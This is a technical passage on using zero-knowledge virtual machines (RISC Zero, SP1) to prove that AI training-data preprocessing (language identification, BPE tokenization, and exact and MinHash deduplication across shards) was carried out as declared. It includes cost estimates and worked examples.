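Groth16 receipts also depend on an elliptic curve called BN254, as do both of SP1's final wrapping steps. On December 6, 2026, the Ethereum Foundation warned that today's computers can attack a cryptographic system behind privacy apps such as Tornado Cash (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). Tornado Cash uses Groth16 on the same curve. If the weakness is in that part of the system, a developer might be able to forge a wrapped proof. The corpus would stay hidden, because the secrecy of a Groth16 proof doesn't depend on the curve being hard to break. RISC Zero users can avoid the curve by stopping at a succinct receipt, but SP1 users who need zero knowledge currently have to rely on it.

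### Joining one stage to the next

Suppose one program filters by language and another removes duplicates. The two proofs describe one pipeline if the R_out of the first equals the R_in of the second. Both programs must also build their trees with the same hash function, document format and order.

The simplest check is to give the verifier both proofs and let it compare the roots. This works even if the stages use different proof systems, but it reveals every intermediate count, which the developer may not want.

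The alternative is to check the earlier proof inside a later guest, which RISC Zero calls composition. One of RISC Zero's examples is an image pipeline with each filter in its own guest and a single receipt for the whole. It works in three steps:

1. The later guest calls a function, `env::verify`, with the earlier program's image ID and journal. This does not check the proof yet. It adds an assumption to the receipt claim, namely that a valid receipt with this image ID and journal exists.
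2. The later run now has a conditional receipt, which verifiers reject.
3. The recursion circuit checks the earlier receipt and the conditional one together, and produces a receipt without the assumption. RISC Zero puts the time for this at under two seconds on a graphics processor.

The final journal needs to contain only the first R_in, the last R_out and whichever counts the developer agrees to publish.

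SP1 has a similar function, which takes the earlier program's verification key and a hash of its public values. It also postpones the check. Succinct's *Security Model* warns that Core proofs, SP1's most basic type, never complete the postponed check, so a verifier should not accept one for a joined pipeline.

### A corpus in three shards

Composition can also join proofs that cover different shards of a corpus. A shard here is a slice of the data, whereas in SP1 the term refers to a slice of a program's run.

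Succinct's *Proof Aggregation* says that proving a single program is generally faster and cheaper than combining several proofs. Splitting the data makes sense when a run would exceed SP1's limits (by default, 24 GiB of the host's memory) or when different parties hold parts of the corpus. A web-scale corpus would exceed the memory limit if one guest had to hold it all.

Take a corpus of 10,000 documents in three shards, with input roots r₁, r₂ and r₃. Before any proving starts, the developer publishes

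R_in = hash(3, r₁, r₂, r₃)

where 3 is the number of shards. Three machines then run the same language filter:

| Shard | Input root | Documents read | Documents kept | Output root |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | r₁ | 4,000 | 1,500 | s₁ |
| 2 | r₂ | 4,000 | 1,900 | s₂ |
| 3 | r₃ | 2,000 | 600 | s₃ |

A second guest, the aggregator, combines the three results. In simplified Rust, its main part looks like this:

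```rust
for shard in &shards {
    env::verify(FILTER_ID, &shard.journal_bytes()).unwrap();
    assert_eq!(shard.params, params);
    inputs.push(shard.input_root);
    outputs.push(shard.output_root);
    read += shard.documents_read;
    kept += shard.documents_kept;
}
env::commit(&(hash_list(&inputs), params, hash_list(&outputs), read, kept));
```

The function `hash_list` hashes the number of items followed by the items in order, so R_out = hash(3, s₁, s₂, s₃). The final journal contains R_in, C, R_out, and the counts 10,000 and 4,000. The verifier compares the journal's R_in with the one the developer published.

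If the developer drops shard 2, the aggregator computes hash(2, r₁, r₃). If the developer counts shard 1 twice in its place, the aggregator computes hash(3, r₁, r₁, r₃). Neither hash matches. A looser threshold on shard 3 would give different parameters and stop the aggregator. The aggregator's code also includes the filter's identifier, FILTER_ID, because a host that could choose the identifier could supply receipts from a program that keeps everything. The verifier has to rebuild both programs, because the aggregator's identifier alone does not show what the filter does.

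Including the number of shards in the hash prevents a developer from counting a shard twice undetected. Some Merkle trees, including Bitcoin's, handle an odd number of items by repeating the last one, so the lists r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₁, r₂, r₃, r₃ have the same root.

This method is enough for stages that process each document separately. Deduplication also has to find copies in different shards, which takes more than adding up the results.

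### Choosing a hash function

SHA-256 dates from 2001, and nearly every programming language has a library for it. Its bit operations are quick on a processor but awkward to express as equations over a finite field. Poseidon and its relatives work directly on field elements, so a proof needs far fewer constraints. SP1's version, Poseidon2, mixes 16 field elements over 28 rounds, and its only nonlinear step is cubing a field element.

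Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that SHA-256 needs about 7,500 constraints for one 64-byte block, while a whole Merkle path of 30 Poseidon hashes needs about 1,500. With one SHA-256 block per level, the same path would need 225,000 constraints, or 150 times as many. The gap is smaller for ordinary text because a Poseidon call absorbs less text than a SHA-256 block holds. If each call absorbs eight field elements with three bytes in each, 1 GB takes about 42 million Poseidon calls, compared with 15.6 million SHA-256 blocks. On the same estimates, SHA-256 would then need roughly 55 times as many constraints. A guest program gets this advantage only if the zkVM has a Poseidon precompile, because Poseidon's multiplications are slow when run as ordinary instructions.

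The drawback is that cryptographers have had less time to attack these functions. Khovratovich (2026), in slides for a research programme that pays people to attack Poseidon, dates the field to about 2016 and says that public scrutiny takes "years, not months". Bhati (2026) attacked versions of Poseidon with up to 28 of 31 rounds. The attack solves a simplified problem, in which parts of the function's input and output must take fixed values. It does not produce two documents with the same hash or carry over directly to Poseidon2. Still, the attack is a reason to be careful with a commitment that has to last for years.

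SHA-256 seems the better choice for the roots that a developer publishes. SP1's proofs would still depend on newer cryptography, because they use Poseidon2 internally. But if someone breaks Poseidon2, a SHA-256 root will still bind the developer to the same corpus, and the developer can prove the claim again with another proof system. If a later training proof needs Poseidon, the last preprocessing guest can hash its output with both functions and publish both roots.

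### The cost of reading 1 GB

Before a guest can filter committed text, it has to copy the text from the host and hash it. RISC Zero's *Guest Optimization Guide* gives enough figures to estimate the cost for 1 GB (a billion bytes) with the SHA-256 precompile:

| Step | Calculation | Cycles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the text from the host | 250 million four-byte words × 1 cycle | 0.25 billion |
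| Hash the text | 15.6 million blocks × 68 cycles | 1.06 billion |
| Total | | 1.31 billion |

For documents of about 5,000 bytes, padding and the upper levels of the Merkle tree add only about 3%. The loop that counts spaces would take more than 4 billion cycles for the same text, so reading committed data takes about a third as many cycles as one of the simplest things a program can do with it. Without the precompile, hashing alone would take tens of billions of cycles.

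Moving memory can add more cycles than the hashing does. RISC Zero divides memory into 1 kB pages, and moving a page into or out of a segment takes about 1,130 cycles on average because the zkVM has to hash the page. A guest that loads the whole gigabyte would use about 1.1 billion cycles to move the pages in, and as many again to move changed pages out. A guest that reads a few documents at a time into the same small area of memory avoids most of this.

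Committing to the output takes less computation if the stage only removes documents, because the guest has already hashed each document it keeps and can build the output tree from those hashes. Tokenization creates new data that the guest must also hash. At four bytes of text per token and four bytes to store each token, 1 GB of text produces another 1 GB of data.

Every separate stage repeats the proving work of reading the documents, so a developer might combine several short filters in one guest, even though changing any filter would then change their shared identifier. Flock, a system for proving hashes in large batches, might reduce this work, and a developer could also avoid most of it by proving only a random sample of documents.

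### What the claim leaves out

R_in fixes the data that went into the program but does not show that this was all the data the developer collected. Sigma Prime describes a similar problem with blockchains. A guest can check an account against the hash of an Ethereum block but cannot check whether the block is real, so the verifier has to compare the hash with the blockchain. For web text, a regulator could download a Common Crawl dump, compute its root and compare that with the developer's. This works only if the format is agreed and the tree contains no secret random values. Licensed books and private chat logs have no public copy to compare with, and a developer could leave them out of R_in.

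The proof also does not show that the program filters well. Succinct states that a proof covers how the binary executed, not whether the binary does what its developer intended. Suppose a blocklist is in lower case and the program does not convert the text to lower case before comparing. The filter would miss every blocked word at the start of a sentence, and the proof would still be valid. Someone has to read and test the code, and the regulator has to decide whether the declared rules are strict enough.

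Finally, a developer could prove that it carefully filtered one corpus and then train on another. Ruling this out requires a proof of training that starts from R_out. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer publishes a hash before training that covers the dataset root, the initial weights and the private description of the run. An extended version adds a hash of the declared data filter. Like the digests in the fine-tuning system of Akgül and colleagues, that hash identifies a filter but doesn't prove that it ran, unless the dataset root is also the R_out of a preprocessing proof. The design is a proposal, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months. It covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

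## Porting and proving language identification and tokenization

Language identification and tokenization are the easiest stages to divide up for proving, because both process each document separately. The difficulty is in porting their code to a zkVM guest, which can change its output. A direct port may also take 20 or more times as many cycles as a careful one.

### What breaks inside a guest

Preprocessing code is often Python that calls compiled libraries, and a guest has no Python interpreter. A developer could compile an interpreter into the guest, but the zkVM would have to prove the interpreter's instructions for every line of Python. It is usually more practical to rewrite in Rust whatever affects the output.

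Small steps around a library call are easy to leave out of the rewrite. For example, fastText's Python function rejects text with line breaks, so scripts usually replace them with spaces first. If that replacement stays on the host, the proof doesn't cover it.

The Rust version may also split text differently from fastText, which ends a word at an ordinary space, a tab, a line break or one of a few other ASCII characters. Rust's standard function for splitting at white space also splits at a non-breaking space, which is common on web pages, so the port can produce two words where fastText produces one. Splitting can also depend on the version of the Unicode tables, which list the characters that count as letters, digits or spaces. Each new version of Unicode adds characters, so code using an old table can split the same text differently from code using a new one. Compiling the table into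 the guest keeps its version the same.

A guest has no operating system either. *Rust compiler changes by zkvm projects*, a comparison of several zkVMs' toolchains, lists the parts of Rust's standard library that do not work on RISC Zero, including the working directory, the temporary folder and process IDs. A development branch of SP1's toolchain also drops command-line arguments and standard input. The guest has to receive its documents through the zkVM's own input functions.

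RISC Zero runs a guest on a single core, so threads do not speed it up, and locks and other tools for coordinating them only add cycles. To work in parallel, a developer has to prove several shards at once on different machines.

Hash maps can make the output vary between runs. Rust's standard map mixes a random value into each hash, which changes the order in which the program reads entries. Python does the same with sets of strings. If the order affects the output, the proved run may not match the original. The guest should sort the entries or use an ordered map. RISC Zero also recommends ordered maps for performance.

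Memory limits depend on the zkVM and its version. A 2025 copy of RISC Zero's *zkVM Technical Specification* limits a program's code and data to 192 MB. The older 32-bit SP1 allowed about 2 GB, according to Succinct's *RV32IM Deviations*.

Newer versions have removed some of these obstacles. RISC Zero's changes to Rust are now part of the standard compiler, and SP1's move to 64 bits has eased its memory limit. But floating-point arithmetic is still missing. Succinct's *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* lists all 62 instructions of the 64-bit core (41 for arithmetic and logic, 10 for control flow and 11 for memory), and none of them works on floating-point numbers. A guest therefore has to emulate each floating-point operation with many integer instructions.

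The same Rust code can usually also run on an ordinary computer, so a developer can compare the port's outputs with the old pipeline's on a few million documents before proving anything.

### How much the compiler can save

Once the port gives the right output, the easiest way to speed it up is to change the compiler settings. Gassmann, Chaliasos and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps in *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance*, compiling 58 programs for RISC Zero and SP1 with LLVM, the compiler framework behind Rust. They tested 64 individual optimizations, called passes, and six standard optimization levels. On average, the standard levels cut proving time by 55.5% on RISC Zero and 51.1% on SP1 compared with unoptimized code.

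The team then searched automatically for combinations of passes that worked better for particular programs. The best result was 2.2 times as fast as `-O3`, the standard level with the largest average gains, but most gains were smaller. Proving became about 17% faster on average for a suite of eight numerical programs, and 3.5% to 6.8% faster for cryptographic ones.

Some optimizations that help an ordinary processor made proving slower:

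| Change to the code | Effect on an ordinary processor | Effect on proving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace a division with shifts and additions | 3.5 times as fast | 40% slower on RISC Zero |
| Split one loop into two | About 8% faster | 5% slower on SP1 |
| Replace a branch with arithmetic | 2.2 times as fast | 18% slower on RISC Zero, 7% on SP1 |

Executing fewer instructions usually makes a zkVM proof faster, even if some of them are divisions, because nearly all instructions take about the same time to prove and branches are never mispredicted. An ordinary processor, by contrast, can run several instructions at once, takes much longer to divide than to add, and loses time when it mispredicts a branch.

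Memory is the main exception. The most harmful pass moves calculations out of loops to avoid repeating them. Used alone, it increased proving time by 13.5% on RISC Zero and 8.4% on SP1 because the resulting code read and wrote memory more often. The most helpful pass was inlining, which replaces a function call with a copy of the function's code and so removes the call instructions. It improved proving time by 22.4% on both zkVMs. The default limit on the size of functions to inline seems far too low for zkVMs. Gassmann and colleagues found a limit about 19 times the default, and benbencik's *compiler optimization zkevm* later arrived at roughly 21 times.

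The study also supports using cycle counts to compare versions of a program. Among differently optimized versions of the same program, the correlation between cycle count and proving time averaged 0.95 on RISC Zero and 0.89 on SP1. These correlations do not show that two different programs with the same cycle count take equally long to prove.

These gains may not carry over exactly to preprocessing code. None of the 58 programs identifies languages or tokenizes text, and the closest one searches text for a pattern. The study tested SP1 4.1.4 and RISC Zero 1.2.4, and Succinct has since given SP1 a new proof system in version 6. At least one slowdown in the study came from storing 64-bit numbers in pairs of 32-bit registers, which SP1 no longer has to do.

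The search for better settings also exposed a serious bug in SP1. Under one combination of passes, a program silently stopped partway through, which made it appear to use 59% fewer cycles, and SP1 still produced a proof that passed verification. Succinct fixed the bug after Gassmann and colleagues reported it. A language filter that stopped this way could leave most of a shard unchecked, so a developer should compare the guest's output with an ordinary run after every change of settings. New settings also change the program identifier, so the developer has to publish the settings with the source code.

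### How fastText identifies a language

fastText's language classifier looks at short sequences of characters, which differ a great deal between languages. "Th" is common in English, for example, and "sz" in Polish. The settings below follow fastText's own tutorial on language identification.

1. The program splits the document into words and marks the ends of each one, so "guide" becomes "<guide>".
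2. It lists every sequence of two, three or four characters, called n-grams. For "<guide>" these include "<g", "gui" and "ide>". There are 6 + 5 + 4 = 15 in all.
3. It hashes each n-gram to a row in a table of two million rows. Each row contains 16 numbers that the classifier learned in training. Some whole words have rows of their own.
4. It averages the rows for the entire document, which gives a list of 16 numbers, v.
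5. It turns v into a probability for each language.

The last step uses a binary tree with a language at the end of each path. At each branch, the classifier multiplies v by another list of 16 learned numbers, u, and adds up the results to get z = u · v. The probability of going one way is

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and the probability of going the other way is 1 − σ(z). The score for English is the product of the probabilities along its path. If that path had two branches, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the score would be 0.72, and the document would pass the Olmo pipeline's threshold of 0.65.

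A guest only needs to compute the English score. The scores for all languages add up to 1, so a document that scores 0.65 for English cannot score higher for any other language. The path to English has five branches, so computing its score takes only 80 multiplications per document. Nearly all the computation is in looking up and adding the rows.

fastText's hash function is easy to port incorrectly. It treats each byte as a signed number, from −128 to 127, because fastText's early models did so. A Rust programmer would normally use unsigned bytes, from 0 to 255. The two versions give the same hashes for plain English letters but not for "é" or Chinese text, so a port with unsigned bytes would look up the wrong rows for most non-English pages. A test on English documents alone could easily miss this error.

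Simple classifiers can run inside zkVMs. RISC Zero's *Rust but Verify* describes using a Rust machine-learning library in a guest for methods such as logistic regression and random forests, and its example uses a small data set about iris flowers. Running a language classifier on web text takes far more arithmetic in total, so the amount of computation per word matters.

### Floating-point numbers and integers

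The table in fastText stores floating-point numbers. RISC Zero emulates floating-point operations, which take 60 to 140 cycles each, compared with one or two for integer operations. Solana, a blockchain whose virtual machine also emulates floating-point arithmetic, reports a similar gap, with a floating-point multiplication using 176 units and an integer one using 8. Solana's machine is not a zkVM, so only the ratio is relevant.

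A five-letter word such as "guide" needs 15 rows of 16 numbers, or 240 additions. With emulation, the additions take between 14,400 and 33,600 cycles. Hashing the n-grams and loading the numbers adds a few hundred more, for an estimated total of 15,000 to 34,000 cycles per word.

The integer version stores every number multiplied by 4,096 and rounded, so 0.1234 becomes 505. A larger multiplier would be more precise, but the sums for a long page could overflow a 32-bit register. Adding one row now takes 16 loads and 16 additions, or 32 cycles. Hashing an n-gram and finding its row takes about 20 more. Fifteen n-grams therefore take about 800 cycles, roughly 20 to 40 times fewer than with emulation.

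These figures leave out the roughly 1,130 cycles RISC Zero takes to move a memory page into a segment. The table takes up 64 MB even as 16-bit integers, and hashing spreads the n-grams over all of it. A word whose 15 rows were all on different pages not yet in the segment would need about 17,000 extra cycles, which would cancel most of the reduction from using integers. The average would be lower because common n-grams recur, but how much lower depends on the text and the segment length.

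To reduce this overhead, the guest can store the total of the 15 rows for each distinct word and reuse it whenever the word reappears. This works for integers because they give the same sum in any order, but with floating-point numbers, adding the word totals could give a slightly different result from adding the rows one by one. Alternatively, the developer could use the compressed classifier that fastText publishes, which is smaller than 1 MB, though its scores differ slightly from the full version's.

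### Why the integer version has to be the real filter

A page might score 0.6501 with the original classifier and 0.6499 with the integer version. If the developer filters its training data with the original but proves the integer version, the page is in the training data but not in the output of the proof. R_out, the commitment to the processed corpus, then does not match the training data, even if every other decision agrees.

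At the scale of a web corpus, some decisions will almost certainly differ. Olmo's language filter scored at least 44.9 billion documents, counting those it removed and those that passed every filter. If one decision in a million changed, about 45,000 documents would move in or out of the corpus.

The developer therefore has to declare the integer version as its pipeline and use it to produce the training data, not just run it for the proof. The same applies to the compressed classifier.

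Proving the original floating-point version would not guarantee a match either. A compiler for an ordinary processor may combine a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds once instead of twice. It may also add several numbers in parallel, which changes the order of the additions. Both optimizations can alter the last digit of a score, and a guest that emulates the operations one at a time would not reproduce the difference.

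Before switching, the developer should test both versions on text whose language is known. Rounding to the nearest 1/4,096 shifts each stored number by at most 1/8,192, so accuracy should hardly change. A regulator could also ask how many documents the two versions label differently.

### Byte-pair encoding, merge by merge

Byte-pair encoding (BPE), which joins neighbouring pieces according to a ranked table, uses only integers and table lookups, so it has no rounding problem. Take the word "bicycle" and a made-up table with five entries:

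| Rank | Pair | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | l + e | le |
| 2 | c + y | cy |
| 3 | c + le | cle |
| 4 | cy + cle | cycle |
| 5 | b + i | bi |

The program goes through these steps:

1. Start: b · i · c · y · c · l · e
2. Merge l and e: b · i · c · y · c · le
3. Merge c and y: b · i · cy · c · le
4. Merge c and le: b · i · cy · cle
5. Merge cy and cle: b · i · cycle
6. Merge b and i: bi · cycle

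No remaining pair is in the table, so "bicycle" becomes two tokens. The pair "b" and "i" was available from the start but was merged last because of its rank.

Two versions of BPE are in use, and they can give different tokens from the same merge table. Jiang and Gong (2026), in *Incremental BPE Tokenization*, explain that the standard version goes through the table once, from the highest rank to the lowest, and applies each rule wherever it fits. The version in the SentencePiece library looks for the highest-ranked pair again after every merge. Suppose rule 1 merges "aa" and "a", and rule 2 merges "a" and "a". For the text "aaaa", the standard version cannot apply rule 1, then applies rule 2 twice and returns "aa" and "aa". SentencePiece applies rule 2 once, which makes rule 1 available, and returns "aaa" and "a".

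For many tokenizers, reordering the table makes the two versions of BPE agree. Jiang and Gong found one exception, Gemma 3, whose rules for runs of line breaks keep the versions from agreeing. A port of Gemma's tokenizer that uses the wrong version could work on most documents but fail on those with several blank lines in a row.

Most current tokenizers also split the text before merging. They use a regular expression that separates words, numbers and punctuation, and merges happen only within a piece. A typical piece is a word with the space before it.

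Preparing such a pattern in a guest can take many cycles that are easy to overlook. *riptoken 0.3.0*, a fast tokenizer's documentation on docs.rs, reports a delay of about 55 milliseconds for patterns with large Unicode tables. On a processor that runs three billion instructions a second, that is about 165 million instructions, which a guest would repeat in every run. riptoken avoids the delay by building the finished tables into the program, which would also work in a guest. Splitting might then take about 15 cycles per byte.

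Merging takes more cycles. For a six-byte piece, a simple program checks five neighbouring pairs, then four, three, two and one, or 15 table lookups in total. At about 50 cycles for each lookup and the work around it, the piece takes about 750 cycles, or 125 per byte.

Unusual text can take far longer. If a page contains 100,000 consecutive copies of the same letter, the pattern may treat them as one piece. A program that searches all the remaining pairs after each merge would need up to five billion comparisons. Jiang and Gong observed this kind of slowdown in OpenAI's tiktoken library and describe a method that avoids it. A developer who ports a simple tokenizer should at least limit the length of a piece, and that limit becomes part of the declared pipeline.

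### Tokenizing each distinct word once

A separate piece of text, such as the word "the", gives the same tokens every time it appears. A guest can therefore merge each distinct piece once, store the result, and look it up after that. Fast ordinary tokenizers already do this. Doubleword's *Gigatoken* lists stored results as one of four main changes behind a recent speedup.

To look up a stored piece, the program hashes its six bytes, finds the entry and compares the text, since two pieces can have the same short hash. This might take 80 cycles. If one piece in 50 is new and needs the full 750 cycles, the average rises to 95 cycles per piece, or about 16 per byte. Splitting the text brings the total to roughly 30 cycles per byte.

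If the guest has not yet stored a piece, it can also check whether the whole piece is in the vocabulary and, if so, return that token without merging anything. riptoken's developer reports that this shortcut works for over 99% of pieces in common English text. However, some vocabularies contain tokens that the merging rules can never produce. The shortcut and the full procedure give different results for these tokens, so the port has to follow whichever one the original tokenizer uses.

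Some tokenizers, such as the one for Meta's Code Llama, merge across the whole text without splitting it first. Storing results by piece does not work for them, because a word's tokens may depend on the neighbouring words.

### Checking tokens from the host

The host can compute the tokens outside the proof and supply them as a hint, which the guest only checks. As Sigma Prime stresses, the proof does not cover the host's code, so the guest's check has to rule out every wrong answer.

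Checking that the tokens spell the right text is not enough, because a dishonest host could split a word in a way the tokenizer never would, such as "bi", "cy" and "cle" for "bicycle". A developer could use such splits to change what the model learns from or to hide a message in the choice of tokens.

GitHub's *So many tokens, so little time* (2024) describes a rule that makes a full check fast. A sequence of tokens is correct if, for every neighbouring pair, tokenizing the pair's combined text gives the same two tokens. The correct tokenization of "bicycle", "bi" and "cycle", passes this test. The pair "cy" and "cle" fails because the tokenizer turns "cycle" into a single token.

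The documentation for GitHub's code, *bpe 0.2.1* on docs.rs, gives an argument for the rule. If a sequence is wrong, the tokenizer would at some point merge across a boundary between two of its tokens. Before the first such merge, all merges take place inside single tokens, so the two tokens beside that boundary go through the same merges as they would alone. The tokenizer would therefore also merge across the boundary if given only the text of those two tokens, and the pair would fail its check.

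*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves the rule formally and also shows that every correct sequence passes. The proof uses the version of BPE that searches for the best pair again after each merge. It covers tables like Llama's, to which some earlier methods did not apply.

The rule holds under certain conditions:

- Every token in the vocabulary must give itself when the tokenizer processes its text. The developer can check this once for the entire vocabulary and remove any token that fails, because the tokenizer never produces it.
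- If the tokenizer splits the text first, the rule applies only within each piece. The guest still has to do the splitting, and it must reject any token that crosses from one piece to the next.
- The pair check must use the same version of BPE as the tokenizer.
- The guest must also confirm that the tokens spell the committed text exactly, with nothing missing or added.

A pair can be checked without tokenizing it again, by looking for merges that would cross the boundary between its two tokens. Such a merge would have to join the end of the first token to the start of the second. For "bi" and "cycle", the possible left parts are "bi" and "i", and the possible right parts are "cycle", "cy" and "c". None of the six combinations is in the merge table, so the pair is correct. A combination that is in the table makes the pair incorrect only if it ranks ahead of the merges that would otherwise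 use up its two parts. GitHub's code needs at most about 14 lookups per pair.

Most English pieces have one token, so there are no pairs to check. The guest fetches the token's text from a table and compares it with the document, which might take 50 cycles. If 5% of pieces have two tokens and need six lookups at 50 cycles each, the average rises by 15 cycles per piece. Including splitting, the total is about 26 cycles per byte.

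For a tokenizer that does not split its text, the guest would have to check a pair at nearly every token. At four bytes per token and 300 cycles per pair, the check would take about 75 cycles per byte. It would also stay fast on the page with 100,000 identical letters, because its cycle count grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

### Estimated cycles per byte

The estimates below assume six bytes per word, including the space. They leave out the 1.3 cycles per byte for reading and hashing the committed text, and the cycles RISC Zero uses to move memory pages.

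| Stage and method | Estimated cycles per byte |
| --- | --- |
| Language identification, emulated floating point | 2,500–5,700 |
| Language identification, integers | 130 |
| Language identification, integers with stored word totals | 20 |
| Tokenization, merging every piece | 140 |
| Tokenization, merging each distinct piece once | 30 |
| Tokenization, checking tokens from the host | 25 |

These estimates come from counting instructions, not from measured runs, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. They are good enough to show that emulated floating-point arithmetic is the worst choice by far, but not whether stored pieces or hints are faster for tokenization. Hints probably have an advantage on RISC Zero, because the guest mainly needs a table of token texts that takes up about 1 MB, while the store of distinct pieces keeps growing and spreads over more memory pages.

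With either stored pieces or hints, splitting the text takes at least half of the tokenization cycles. Results from ordinary computers give this some support, as GitHub's fastest encoder ran almost four times as fast without splitting. For a developer already using either method, splitting is therefore the next step to optimize. A custom circuit is another option, but it would have to reproduce the splitting pattern and its Unicode tables exactly.

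With the fastest methods, the two stages together take about 45 cycles per byte, or 45 billion cycles for 1 GB of text. A developer can check this on a small sample before generating any proofs, because a RISC Zero guest can read its cycle count before and after each function.

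## Proving deduplication and data mixing across the corpus

A developer cannot prove deduplication one shard at a time, as it can with a language filter. If one copy of the bicycle guide is in shard 1 and another in shard 3, a separate proof for each shard would correctly show no duplicates, and both copies would stay in the training data. Limits on the amount of web text have the same problem, because three shards that each stay under the limit can exceed it together.

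Deduplicating shards separately can miss most of the copies. When the Olmo team removed exact copies, a pass within each crawl removed 24% of the documents, and a pass across all crawls then removed another 43%. Deduplicating and proving each crawl separately would therefore have missed nearly two thirds of the exact copies.

Some pipelines deliberately deduplicate in parts. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found that deduplicating each crawl separately produced better models than deduplicating all 96 crawls together. Separate deduplication left 20 trillion tokens, while global deduplication left 4 trillion. In one old crawl, the documents that global deduplication kept were worse than the ones it removed. A proof can use the same parts, but the claim must name them, and a rule fixed in advance must assign documents to them. Otherwise a developer could keep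 both copies of a document by putting them in different parts.

*The Nordic Pile* (2023) describes finding copies across shards by deduplicating every pair of shards, which would take 496 runs for 32 shards. Sorting finds them with a single list instead.

### Exact copies

To find exact copies, a program can sort the documents' fingerprints so that copies end up next to each other. Sorting n items takes roughly n · log₂ n comparisons, or about 35 per document for the 38.7 billion documents that entered Olmo's deduplication. The guest can avoid this work. The host sorts the list by any method and supplies the result as a hint, and the guest checks two things:

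1. The sorted list contains the same fingerprints as the documents, each the same number of times.
2. No fingerprint is smaller than the one before it.

Both checks take a single pass. *PoneglyphDB* (2024), a system for proving the results of database queries, checks sorting this way, using a number of constraints proportional to the number of rows. *Sisu* (2024), a design for a bridge between blockchains, uses the method to prove that no public key appears twice in a list, which is almost the same task as finding exact copies.

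Checking that two lists have the same contents is called a permutation check. For fingerprints a₁ to aₙ, take the polynomial

(X + a₁) · (X + a₂) · … · (X + aₙ)

*Atlas* (2026) explains that a polynomial splits into factors of this kind in only one way. Two lists therefore give the same polynomial only if they have the same contents. The guest replaces X with a random number z and compares the two products, so it does not need to expand the polynomials.

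Suppose five documents have the fingerprints 71, 23, 71, 58 and 40, the arithmetic is modulo 101, and z is 5. Adding z to each fingerprint and multiplying the results gives 76 · 28 · 76 · 63 · 45, which is 88 modulo 101. The sorted list 23, 40, 58, 71, 71 also gives 88. If the host changes one 71 to 72 to hide the copy, the product becomes 36 and the check fails.

Two different lists can still agree by chance, with probability at most n divided by the size of the field, according to *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025). For 38.7 billion documents, a field with about 2³¹ elements gives no protection, because the list has more entries than the field has elements. With a 256-bit prime, the bound falls to about 2⁻²²⁰, and RISC Zero has a precompile that multiplies two 256-bit numbers modulo a third in 10 cycles.

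The host must not know z when it makes the sorted list. If it knew that z was 5, it could replace the two 71s with 72 and 91. The list 23, 40, 58, 72, 91 is in order, has no duplicates, and also gives 88. The guest therefore has to compute z by hashing commitments to both lists, much as *A verified algebraic representation of Cairo program execution* (2021) describes for permutation checks in Cairo.

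For a corpus in many shards, the work could proceed as follows:

1. The host computes all the fingerprints, sorts them, cuts the sorted list into slices, and commits to every shard's fingerprints and every slice. The hash of all these commitments is z.
2. One group of guests reads the documents, computes their fingerprints and multiplies the factors for each shard.
3. Another group reads the slices, compares neighbours and multiplies the factors for each slice.
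4. The aggregator recomputes z from the commitments, checks that every guest used it, and compares the total product for the documents with the total for the slices. It also compares the last fingerprint in each slice with the first in the next.

*Communication Efficient Checking of Big Data Operations* (2017) splits the check of an ordinary distributed sort in a similar way. The check can compare sums of hashes instead of products, but then it requires a hash function that can be trusted to behave randomly.

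The deduplication result must also get back to the shards, where documents are kept or dropped. One way is to sort records instead of bare fingerprints, with each record containing a document's fingerprint, its position in the corpus, and a flag for whether to keep it. The host supplies the flag as a hint to the guest that reads the document. In the sorted list, the flag must be 1 for the first record with a given fingerprint and 0 for the rest. Since the permutation check covers whole records, the host cannot use one flag in the shard and another in the sorted list.

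A record like this fits in a single 256-bit number. In a smaller field, the guest would first have to combine the parts of the record with random weights, as *VerfGraph* (2026) does for rows of a graph database. The fingerprint can be part of the SHA-256 hash that the guest has already computed for the Merkle tree, if that hash covers only the text. The fingerprint should be longer than Olmo's 128 bits because, even with a good hash function, a large developer might be able to make the approximately 2⁶⁴ tries needed to find two documents with the same 128-bit fingerprint.

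These steps take roughly 250 cycles per document on RISC Zero. The two products take about 120, hashing the record in both lists takes 70, and building records and comparing neighbours takes the rest. For a 5,000-byte document, the total is 0.05 cycles per byte, compared with 1.3 for reading and hashing the text.

### How MinHash finds near-duplicates

Near-duplicates have different fingerprints, so a program has to compare their contents. MinHash treats a document as a set of shingles, which are overlapping sequences of words. If each shingle is five words long, "How to fix a bicycle chain" has two, "how to fix a bicycle" and "to fix a bicycle chain".

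Suppose the two copies of the bicycle guide share 900 words and end with different footers of 50 words. Each has 946 shingles, assuming none repeats, and 896 appear in both. Their Jaccard similarity, the shared fraction of all their distinct shingles, is therefore

s = 896 / (946 + 946 − 896) ≈ 0.90

Computing this for every pair of documents is infeasible. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an early open training set, estimates that comparing even short signatures for all pairs in that set would have taken several hundred thousand years.

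To make a signature, the program applies a hash function to every shingle in a document and keeps the smallest result, then repeats this with other hash functions. For each function, the probability that two documents have the same minimum is s, because every shingle found in either document is equally likely to have the smallest hash, and the minima match if that shingle is in both.

The program then divides the signature into b bands of r hashes and treats two documents as a match if they agree on every hash in at least one band. The probability of agreeing on a whole band is sʳ, so the probability of a match is

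1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

Penedo and colleagues use 14 bands of 8 hashes. At a similarity of 0.75, s⁸ is about 0.100. The probability that no band matches is 0.900¹⁴, or about 0.23, so the documents match with a probability of 77%. At 0.80, s⁸ is 0.168 and the match probability is 92%. Penedo and colleagues give the same match probabilities, along with 56% at 0.70 and 98.8% at 0.85. The two copies of the bicycle guide would match with a probability of more than 99.9%.

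A developer that can choose the hash functions can use this randomness to keep a particular pair of documents from being detected as duplicates. A pair with a similarity of 0.75 goes undetected 23% of the time, so a developer that tried ten sets of hash functions would have a better than 90% chance of finding one that misses it. The hash functions therefore have to be fixed in advance. ModelScope's *Source code for data_juicer.ops.deduplicator.document_minhash_deduplicator*, for example, always generates them from the seed 42. If a guest does the same, a verifier can see the seed in the published source.

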